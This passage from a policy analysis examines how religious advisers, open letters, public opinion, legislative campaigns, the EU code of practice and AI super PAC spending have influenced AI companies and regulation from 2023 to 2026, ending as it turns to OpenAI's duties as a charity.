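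Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive and a partner in the project, wants the talks to produce "a set of norms or principles" that companies will follow. The organisers planned further roundtables in cities including Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. The talks have an advantage over Anthropic's own meetings because they include several companies, and a rule they all followed would not put any one of them at a disadvantage. But the covenant could easily end up like the Rome Call, with support from more religions but still nobody to check whether companies comply. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under Joe Biden, called such efforts "at best" a distraction.

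### What advisers lack

Neither the companies nor their guests have described any formal powers for religious advisers.

| Power | What an adviser could do with it | What advisers have had in practice |
|---|---|---|
| A vote | Help decide the wording of a model's values | A chance to comment |
| A veto | Block a disputed value or a model's release | Nothing similar |
| Access to information | Check whether advice changed the training or the test results | Conversations with researchers |
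| A right to publish | Warn the public that a company had ignored a danger | Interviews, some of them anonymous |

The lack of information may be the most serious of these gaps, because an adviser who isn't kept informed cannot tell whether the company used her advice. Confidentiality makes the gap worse by keeping information from the public too. In about 2018, Green and his colleagues worked on ethics materials with Google and with other companies "that we still can't talk about". He told Religion News Service that some of those companies later had trouble with ethics. The public might have learned something from his account of what went wrong if he had been free to give it.

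AI companies can choose to give outsiders real power. In 2023 Anthropic announced a trust whose members hold no shares in the company but can select some of its directors. Religious advisers may not want that much responsibility, and few would be qualified to veto a model's release on technical grounds. A company would give up much less control by granting them the right to see what it did with their advice and to publish a response.

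### Lobbying before the encyclical

On 29 April 2026, representatives of Google, Meta and Amazon briefly met Leo in St Peter's Square. They then spent hours at the French embassy to the Holy See discussing child protection with Paolo Ruffini, the Vatican's head of communications. Politico's *Silicon Valley Takes Its AI Pitch to Pope Leo* (2026), which draws on interviews with seven people, describes this as part of a quiet lobbying push ahead of the encyclical. In early May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, discussed AI and work with Tighe at an event hosted by the US embassy.

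These meetings probably came too late to change much in the encyclical. Leo signed it 16 days after the French embassy meeting, so the text must have been nearly finished when the companies arrived. The Vatican also guarded it closely. Even many bishops received only short summaries before the release, according to National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026).

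Companies had better chances to influence the encyclical earlier. In June 2025 the Vatican hosted executives from Google, Meta, Anthropic and others at a conference on AI and corporate governance. One of its two chairs was a partner at a law firm that advises some of the largest technology companies. Politico also reports that businesses contributed to the encyclical's preparation. Outsiders can't compare what the companies asked for with what Pope Leo wrote without seeing those contributions and the successive drafts.

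### Olah at the launch

On 25 May, Olah sat three seats from Pope Leo at the encyclical's presentation. Leo gave him special thanks, "almost as if he were a head of state", in the words of The Star's *To understand Pope Leo's efforts on AI* (2026). Hedges (2026) notes in *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* that insiders explained the invitation as a sign that Leo was serious about engaging the wider world.

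In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026), Olah followed his admission about the companies' incentives with a request for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". He wanted the Church to help share AI's gains with poor countries, imagine how people can flourish alongside AI, and understand what AI models are. His remarks were unusually candid for an executive, but he did not ask for any law or offer critics any new way to hold his company to account.

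Camosy thought his appearance would give the encyclical credibility in Silicon Valley. Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, got to appear beside one of the world's best-known moral leaders. Critics called this "pope-washing", meaning that a company uses religious leaders to distract from its other conduct. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, worried that the appearance might endorse the idea that superintelligent AI is acceptable as long as people can understand what it is thinking.

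### Did Anthropic shape the text?

The political writer Kyle Saunders subtitled his essay on the encyclical "Anthropic Wrote the Papal Encyclical". In *AIPolitics 17*, Saunders points to two passages in paragraph 98, where Leo writes that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built" and that their internal representations remain unknown. Olah has long described models in similar terms, and he said in his speech at the launch that they are "grown". But Saunders admits that he has no documentary evidence that Anthropic drafted any of the encyclical.

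ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude*, by a Catholic technology analyst, offers the more modest explanation that Anthropic "most likely" gave the Church technical background, much as companies do for governments preparing to regulate them. This is also a guess, but it better explains the passages that criticise companies like Anthropic.

The word "cultivated" is weak evidence for either view, because the idea was already common. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, titled a chapter of their 2025 book "Grown, Not Crafted". A Vatican drafter could have taken the idea from them, from Olah, or from an adviser who knew the field. A less common phrase that appeared first in an Anthropic submission and later in a draft would be much stronger evidence.

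The encyclical's positions count against the idea that Anthropic wrote it. Leo writes in the third chapter, *Technology and Dominance*, that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" and do not understand what they produce. Olah told the same audience that his team had found internal states that "functionally mirror" joy and fear, and that he did not know what this meant. Leo also objects to a few people deciding a machine's morality, which fairly describes how Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution. The encyclical does not explicitly mention catastrophic risk, one of Anthropic's main public concerns.

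The public record shows that Anthropic consulted Catholic advisers, including a Vatican official, on its constitution, and that Olah spoke at the launch. It does not show who wrote paragraph 98. Anthropic may have influenced some of the wording, directly or through those advisers, but there is no good evidence that it changed what Leo asked governments and companies to do.

### Whether companies have captured their critics

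A company rarely needs a bribe to capture a religious adviser, who may come to like the researchers he meets, depend on them for information, and hesitate to criticise them in case they stop inviting him. All four participants who spoke to The Washington Post thought Anthropic was sincere. They may well be right, but they had met its staff in friendly conditions and could not check what the company did afterwards. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, suggests judging companies by their actions and incentives instead of trying to work out whether their executives are sincere.

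The clearest financial tie concerns Éric Salobir, the French priest who brought the technology companies to Leo in April. He advises the Holy See and also chairs the executive committee of the Human Technology Foundation, whose members include Google, Palantir and Qualcomm. The Vatican would avoid an obvious conflict of interest by having someone else choose which companies meet the pope, though the tie does not show that Salobir favours the companies. Sullivan's institute at Notre Dame has more independent funding. It received $50 million for work on faith and AI from the Lilly Endowment, a foundation whose wealth came from the drug company Eli Lilly.

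Camosy's case is harder to judge. In March 2026, five months after that first email, he organised a court brief by Catholic scholars supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Holy See had opposed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, so Catholic ethicists had good reasons to take Anthropic's side without any prompting. A suspicious reader could still see the brief as a favour in return for Anthropic's attention to Catholic thinkers. A better test of the scholars' independence would be whether they publicly oppose Anthropic when Catholic teaching conflicts with its business.

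By that standard, the Vatican does not look captured. After a decade of friendly meetings, Leo still asked for legal limits and independent oversight, which burden companies more than voluntary principles do. In October he also opposed legal personality for AI, although Anthropic takes the possible moral status of its models seriously. The subtler danger is that the companies choose which subjects are discussed. A priest who spends two days discussing whether Claude could be a child of God has less time to ask who would be liable if Claude helped someone attack a hospital.

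### Which traditions, and who settles their disagreements

Anthropic consulted mostly Christians at first and a wider range of religious groups later. Published accounts of the New York roundtable list no Muslim or Buddhist group, though the lists are incomplete. If no Muslims attended, the meeting lacked representatives of a religion followed by about a quarter of the world's population. The Rome Call has been more inclusive in this respect, since both Muslim and Buddhist leaders have signed it.

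Inviting one leader from each religion would leave out the views of many believers. A bishop, a theology professor and a Catholic nurse in Manila may want different things from a chatbot, and AI companies are least likely to invite the nurse. People with no religion, roughly a quarter of humanity, also have moral views. Anthropic says it has talked to humanist thinkers and plans to meet lawyers, psychologists and writers.

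Members of the same church can disagree about AI. Despite what Leo wrote about joy and pain, Cardinal Michael Czerny said at the launch that the question of machine consciousness "remains open to various interpretations", according to ChinaTalk. The differences between religions are wider. "Religious communities see priorities differently," Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis said after the roundtable.

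A vote among advisers might not settle such disagreements. In an invented example, three traditions rank three ways for Claude to answer the mourner who wants to talk to his dead mother: refuse, agree, or agree for a few minutes and then suggest that he call a friend.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition A | Refuse | Agree briefly | Agree |
| Tradition B | Agree briefly | Agree | Refuse |
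| Tradition C | Agree | Refuse | Agree briefly |

Two of the three prefer refusing to agreeing briefly, and two prefer agreeing briefly to agreeing without limits. But two also prefer agreeing without limits to refusing, so every option loses to another by two votes to one. If the company held two rounds of voting, it could get any of the three results by choosing which pair came first.

There is currently no vote. Anthropic says it wants Claude to draw on many traditions "with equal depth and rigor" rather than be bound to one tradition's worldview. This is a reasonable aim for a product that people of every faith use, but it is also a moral position, and a believer who thinks one tradition is true has no reason to accept it as neutral. The Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, points out that the model reconciles conflicting traditions internally, before the user sees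 anything. The mourner would read one gentle answer without learning that his own religion's leaders had argued against it.

Anthropic could give users more choice by having Claude say when traditions disagree and ask users which one matters to them. That would work for many questions about grief, but less well where one person's choice could endanger others. In those cases, a company could publish the disputed question, each tradition's answer and the company's reasons for the rule it chose, so that people whose answer was not adopted could challenge the decision.

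## Open letters, public opinion and campaigns for legislation

Private advice can help only companies that want it, so binding the others requires a law. To get a law, campaigners usually have to draw attention to a problem, win over public opinion and find a legislator to sponsor a bill. The bill then has to get through votes and amendments, and a governor or president has to sign it.

Most attempts fail in the middle of this process. In the US Congress of 2023–24, fewer than 2% of the bills introduced became law, and most of the others never came to a vote. The process also favours a bill's opponents, who need to defeat it at only one stage. A bill with a 70% chance of passing each of six stages would pass all of them only about 12% of the time. This helps to explain why AI safety campaigners' clearest federal success so far was blocking a proposal.

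### Three open letters

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 and 2025 letters below. Mathematicians wrote the third.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Fields medallists' declaration, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | More than 30,000, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | More than 100,000, including Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | 25 winners of mathematics' best-known prize, including Terence Tao |
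| Demand | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | In effect, stop treating famous unsolved problems as a benchmark |
| What followed | No company announced a pause | No government adopted the ban | OpenAI solved more famous problems within weeks |
| Highest grade of influence | Wording, at most | Attention | Attention, perhaps wording |

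The pause letter asked competitors to stop voluntarily but gave them no reason to trust each other. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This may not have been compliance, since he also said the letter lacked technical nuance, and OpenAI had only just released GPT-4. Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company that July.

European politicians took more notice. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns, and called for a summit of world leaders and for rules on powerful general-purpose models. Their statement is good evidence that the letter got their attention, but weaker evidence that it changed the AI Act, because EU governments had already discussed rules for general-purpose AI in 2022.

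In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no demands on companies, which probably made it easier for executives to sign.

The 2025 statement was signed by people who rarely agree, including Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI. This breadth makes it harder for either American party to dismiss the demand as the other's. But the statement did not set a deadline or specify which government should act first.

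Tao and the other medallists addressed companies instead of legislators. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but argues that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. OpenAI kept publishing solutions that autumn, one of them under a title about building "scientific understanding" with academics. The title may reflect the declaration's influence, but OpenAI already had reason to seek mathematicians' approval. Companies rely on outside experts to check proofs and judge whether they matter, which gives mathematicians some leverage if they are willing to withhold that help.

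### When executives asked for restraint

By September 2026, calls for restraint were coming from inside the industry, from Amodei, Altman, Musk and more than 1,000 employees. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the executives' warnings met "political intransigence in Washington".

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of congressional bills to regulate or promote the AI industry. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but unlikely to move quickly. Trump still opposed regulation, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive.

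On 24 September, ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reported that nearly half the states were warning of risks to national security and infrastructure. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that five days later, Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation. Their companies signed a voluntary accord instead.

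The executives were better placed to get a bill than any campaign group, so their failure suggests that a lack of attention was no longer the main obstacle. One obstacle was opposition from Trump, who described AI as a race with China in which there was no second place. Another was that the executives had not agreed on a text. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Amodei, as he signed the accord, said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

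### What polls show

American polls have found broad support for caution about AI:

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop quickly |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
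| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Which view of developing superhuman AI is closest to yours? | 64% chose "not until it is proven safe and controllable" or "never" |

(The questions are shortened.) In random samples of this size, chance alone moves a result by about two percentage points, and wording can move it much further. In 2024 two organisations polled Californians about the same AI safety bill, SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. In its July poll, 59% supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that it would create a new regulatory agency and that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and 28% supported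 it.

Gallup's question is the most informative of the three because it mentions a drawback, slower development. Matsui (2025), a letter by a Democratic congresswoman from California, cited Gallup's 80% figure to argue against federal pre-emption and noted that 79% of Republicans agreed. She left out the question's reference to slower development, which would have strengthened her case.

Pew's surveys also offer a rough test of whether open letters change public opinion. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The pause letter came out during that period, but so did a great deal of news about ChatGPT. The figure then barely changed for two years, despite many more letters and warnings.

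Opinion has less effect on legislators when voters care more about other things. AI was rarely the headline issue in the 2026 campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). Data centres are the exception. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on 3 November. A ballot measure turns opinion directly into a formal decision, without a legislative sponsor or a governor's signature. But these votes mostly reflect worries about electricity bills, water and land. They don't set rules for how developers test models, and a company can often build elsewhere.

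### California, from SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress.

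That August, legislators weakened the bill after criticism from Anthropic and others. They dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The bill passed both chambers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company was using a model in a risky setting.

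Newsom's stated reasons support a broader law, which his opponents in the industry would have liked even less. Those reasons may have been sincere, but they don't explain why he later signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. Industry pressure and the burden on companies explain the two decisions better, because the bills differed most in how much they required.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
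|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
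| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a policy. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener then expanded SB 53, originally a bill on whistleblowers and public computing, to follow its recommendations. Two of SB 1047's sponsors also backed SB 53, as did the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI and several technology trade groups opposed it. The July version required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September.

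Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The sponsors won a formal decision, the third grade of influence, by dropping the duties that companies most disliked. The veto may have helped them, since it led to the report that made a transparency law look moderate.

It is less clear whether SB 53 has changed what companies do. Several developers had already published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, and they might have continued without the law. The law does let the state act when a company breaks its framework, so the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI could lead to a fine. It also gave other states something to build on. The Illinois bill, for example, includes the third-party audits that California dropped.

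### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

SB 53 might have been unenforceable if Congress had blocked state AI laws three months earlier. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill. Under the moratorium, no state could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", with few exceptions, as quoted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Under the Senate Commerce Committee's version, states that restricted AI could instead lose access to $500 million in new broadband funding, Reason reported.

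Supporters of pre-emption reasonably argue that a model works the same way in every state, and that a company following 50 sets of rules spends money on lawyers that it could spend on engineers. Small companies would find this hardest. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, Trump also said in a later order on the subject that a patchwork of state laws could affect interstate commerce and slow innovation. The 2025 proposal's weakness was that it would have removed the state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

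Politicians from both parties opposed the moratorium. The 260 state lawmakers who signed a letter against it included 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, and Republican governors also wrote to Congress to oppose it. The Washington Stand's *A 10-Year AI Moratorium Will Leave Americans ‘Manipulated’* (2025), from the news outlet of a conservative Christian group, reported that prosecutors warned the moratorium would leave them unable to protect children from AI-generated sexual abuse images. It counted about 75 existing laws in 26 states that the moratorium put at risk.

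On 30 June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, both Republicans, announced a compromise. Its main flaw, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) pointed out, was that it protected state laws on subjects such as child safety only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. More than 130 organisations concerned with children's safety and consumer protection wrote to Senate leaders the same day to oppose it.

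By that evening Blackburn had abandoned the deal, and she helped lead an amendment to strike the moratorium. The amendment passed 99 to 1 at about 4.30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

The lopsided vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Brown and O'Brien, in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, quote the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, as saying that hours earlier "it looked like the moratorium might have survived". Democrats were united against it and the Republican majority was slim, so a handful of Republican dissenters were enough to defeat it, as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) explained. Blackburn's decision settled the outcome, and once the moratorium was going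 to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it.

Child-safety groups may well have influenced Senator Marsha Blackburn. Their letter arrived on the day she changed her mind, and she gave the same reason they did. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) called the vote a win for "children, creators, and conservatives". The word "creators" suggests another explanation, because Tennessee, her state, has a large music industry and a law, the ELVIS Act, that protects singers from AI copies of their voices. Blackburn also announced a run for governor five weeks later, which gave her a reason to defend the state's laws. A mixture of these motives seems most likely.

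### Pre-emption after the vote

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pre-empt state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress passes every year. Trump publicly demanded "one Federal Standard" on 18 November, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). A coalition of civil rights and consumer groups sent its letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), the next day. More than 290 state lawmakers wrote in opposition on 24 November, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) announced another letter that week. In early December the leaders left pre-emption out of the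 bill.

Trump then signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law overriding those that conflicted with his policy. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. Federal law overrides state law under the US Constitution, but Congress has to pass it or authorize an agency to make the rule. EPIC has contested each federal move since then on these grounds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

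The order barred officials from proposing to override state laws that protect children, an exemption that the House's moratorium had lacked. Child-safety groups had objected to that gap, so the exemption is good evidence that they influenced the wording of federal policy. However, the exemption does not protect laws such as SB 53.

In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years but require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption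 of state laws*, 2026).

The draft exposed a possible split among opponents of pre-emption. Groups worried about frontier models might reasonably accept a freeze in return for audits that SB 53 lacks, but those audits would do little for groups worried about chatbots and children. Senator Marsha Blackburn herself now supports a single federal rulebook, provided it gives technology companies a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Her office's *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out her bill.

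Companies have also been lobbying the people who write these texts. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted pre-emption. Few churches or parents' groups could pay for such a trip.

Congress has still not passed a law pre-empting state AI laws, so they remain in force unless a court blocks them. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible. The question for campaigners is therefore changing from whether Congress should override the states to what campaigners should accept in return for pre-emption.

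### What religious groups added

In June 2025 the National Association of Evangelicals, which represents dozens of Protestant denominations, signed a letter against the moratorium from the Logos & Sofia Coalition (2025), whose members included an imam at Duke University, Mormon Women for Ethical Government and the National Latino Evangelical Coalition. The association's *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* argued that people, unlike machines, are made in the image of God, and that the bill forced states to choose between regulating AI and getting broadband money. It also linked to a form for writing to Congress.

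MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* reports that 43 faith leaders sent a similar letter about the defence bill in November. They included many rabbis and Brian Green, the Catholic technology ethicist who visited Anthropic the following month. The letter focused on children, intimate images made without consent, workers and states' rights. It did not mention the loss of control over powerful models, so these leaders helped protect SB 53 largely as a side effect.

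Southern Baptists have a much larger organisation, with over 13 million members in roughly 50,000 churches, but their part in this fight is harder to trace. In June 2023 they became the first national denomination to adopt a statement on AI ethics. Their policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), called the statement the cornerstone of its advocacy on AI (ERLC, 2023) and wrote to members of Congress that summer to ask for policies that respect human dignity. ERLC's policy brief *Support Efforts to Shape Artificial Intelligence and Technology that Emphasize Human Dignity* does not mention pre-emption. Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which Southern Baptist leaders issued in June 2026, is mainly advice to ministers.

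In May 2025, 18 pastors asked President Trump for an advisory council that would consider what AI should do as well as what it can do, Fox News reported. Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force 17 months later, but it is quite unlike the council they requested because all its members are officials.

Catholic bishops and evangelical Latino leaders wrote to the Senate opposing both the immigration crackdown and the AI moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, according to The Christian Post's *Catholic bishops, Evangelical Latino group oppose Trump’s Big Beautiful Bill*. The Senate removed the moratorium but kept the immigration crackdown. Republicans were united on immigration but divided over the moratorium, which suggests that faith leaders could at most help wavering Republicans to dissent.

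*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, praised a coalition of "state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions, whistleblowers, and other public advocates" after the decision. The group had an incentive to describe the movement as broad, and its statement doesn't show which members of the coalition changed a vote. The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025) credited Republican legislators instead.

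The evidence suggests that religious groups received attention and perhaps played a small part in two formal decisions. State legislators and attorneys general probably mattered more, because senators from both parties knew them and these state officials were defending their own powers. Defenders of state laws also have to keep winning. In *The Threat to Erase State AI & Online Safety Laws*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a child-safety group, compared the work to fighting a hydra.

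### The European contrast

Campaigners in the European Union could help write the detailed rules for frontier models because the AI Act had already passed. The act left many duties vague, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice explaining how developers of general-purpose models can comply. They worked on it from September 2024 to July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Bengio chaired one working group, and his vice-chairs included Daniel Privitera, who runs the KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of another group. Drafting the code gave people from non-profits far more influence over the rules than writing to legislators would have.

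The final code requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In most cases they must also let independent evaluators test these models. The safety researchers who took part had wanted such provisions for years.

Human rights groups did less well. In March 2025 the third draft made it optional to assess risks such as discrimination. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process in protest. Under the final text, developers are to consider risks to fundamental rights, but these are not among the four risks they must always assess. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that model developers had privileged access to the drafters.

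Most leading developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Civil society clearly influenced the wording, which the Commission endorsed in a formal decision. The code's effect on developers' conduct will be easier to judge now that the Commission can impose fines.

In July 2025, after the EU had passed the AI Act, more than 40 European executives published an open letter asking for a two-year pause on parts of it. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. More than 120 civil society groups and unions objected to the package of changes that included the delay. The delay became law in July 2026, shortly before the first of these rules would have applied, and moved them to December 2027, or to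 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

The executives came closer to getting the pause they asked for than the signatories of the 2023 letter did. But their letter may not have caused the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed were late and the American government had been attacking the EU's digital rules. European campaigners did not prevent the delay to the rules for systems that affect most people's jobs and loans, but they kept the duties for frontier models, which went ahead on time even though the executives had wanted to postpone them too.

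The AI Act still achieved more than most American campaigns. It accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries gained between the two editions of Adams and colleagues' global index.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Companies and investors that dislike AI rules can also try to replace the legislators who write them. In the United States they use super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Brockman was therefore funding a campaign to override state AI laws while OpenAI was asking California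 for a stronger one.

The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In July its affiliate announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Funding from such a donor gives safety campaigners more resources, but it also makes it easier for opponents to say that one AI company is paying to burden its rivals.

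Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he came second. His defeat was a warning to other legislators, which seems to have been part of the purpose of the spending against him. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's committees as trying to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

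AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to Stan. In the general election, Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. This choice makes a committee's success rate misleading, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, could advertise a success rate of about 92% even though it won only 10 of 18 competitive races, because it also won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite.

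Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, the group's largest spending on a competitive general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The side backed by the crypto and AI industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races that news organisations called, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, though most of the money came from crypto.

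These defeats are only weak evidence that voters were rejecting AI money. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including Public First's, because it was a very good year for Democrats, though *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger about data centres contributed to the Democrats' success. In October, Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

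The money's main effect may be that state legislators who saw what Bores faced decide not to introduce AI bills, which election results would not show. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, more than enough to fund campaigns like the one against Bores in two other primaries. But its opponents have shown that they can outspend it in a race they care about, and the legislators elected in November have seen how voters respond to data centres.

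## Pressure on companies through courts, staff and investors

AI companies can outspend campaigners in an election, but they still have to obey judges, keep skilled staff and raise money. Outsiders and employees can use these constraints to put pressure on them without waiting for a new law.

Courts have the most power to compel a company, but few people can use them. A plaintiff in the United States usually has to show that the company has injured her or is about to, or point to a statute that lets her sue. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, could sue OpenAI in August 2025, and the company announced parental controls within about a week. Someone who only feared harm from a future model could not have brought that case. Charities are a partial exception, because a state official can enforce their duties to the public and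 anyone may ask that official to act. Campaigners could take this route with OpenAI, which began as a charity, but not with Google or Meta.

### OpenAI's duties as a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work, benefits all of humanity. A California official reminded the company in a December 2024 letter that its founding articles "irrevocably dedicated" its assets to that purpose, Johnson reported for the news site CalMatters.

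The people a charity serves usually cannot sue it themselves. In Delaware, the attorney general represents them, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general has similar authority because OpenAI operates and holds assets there.

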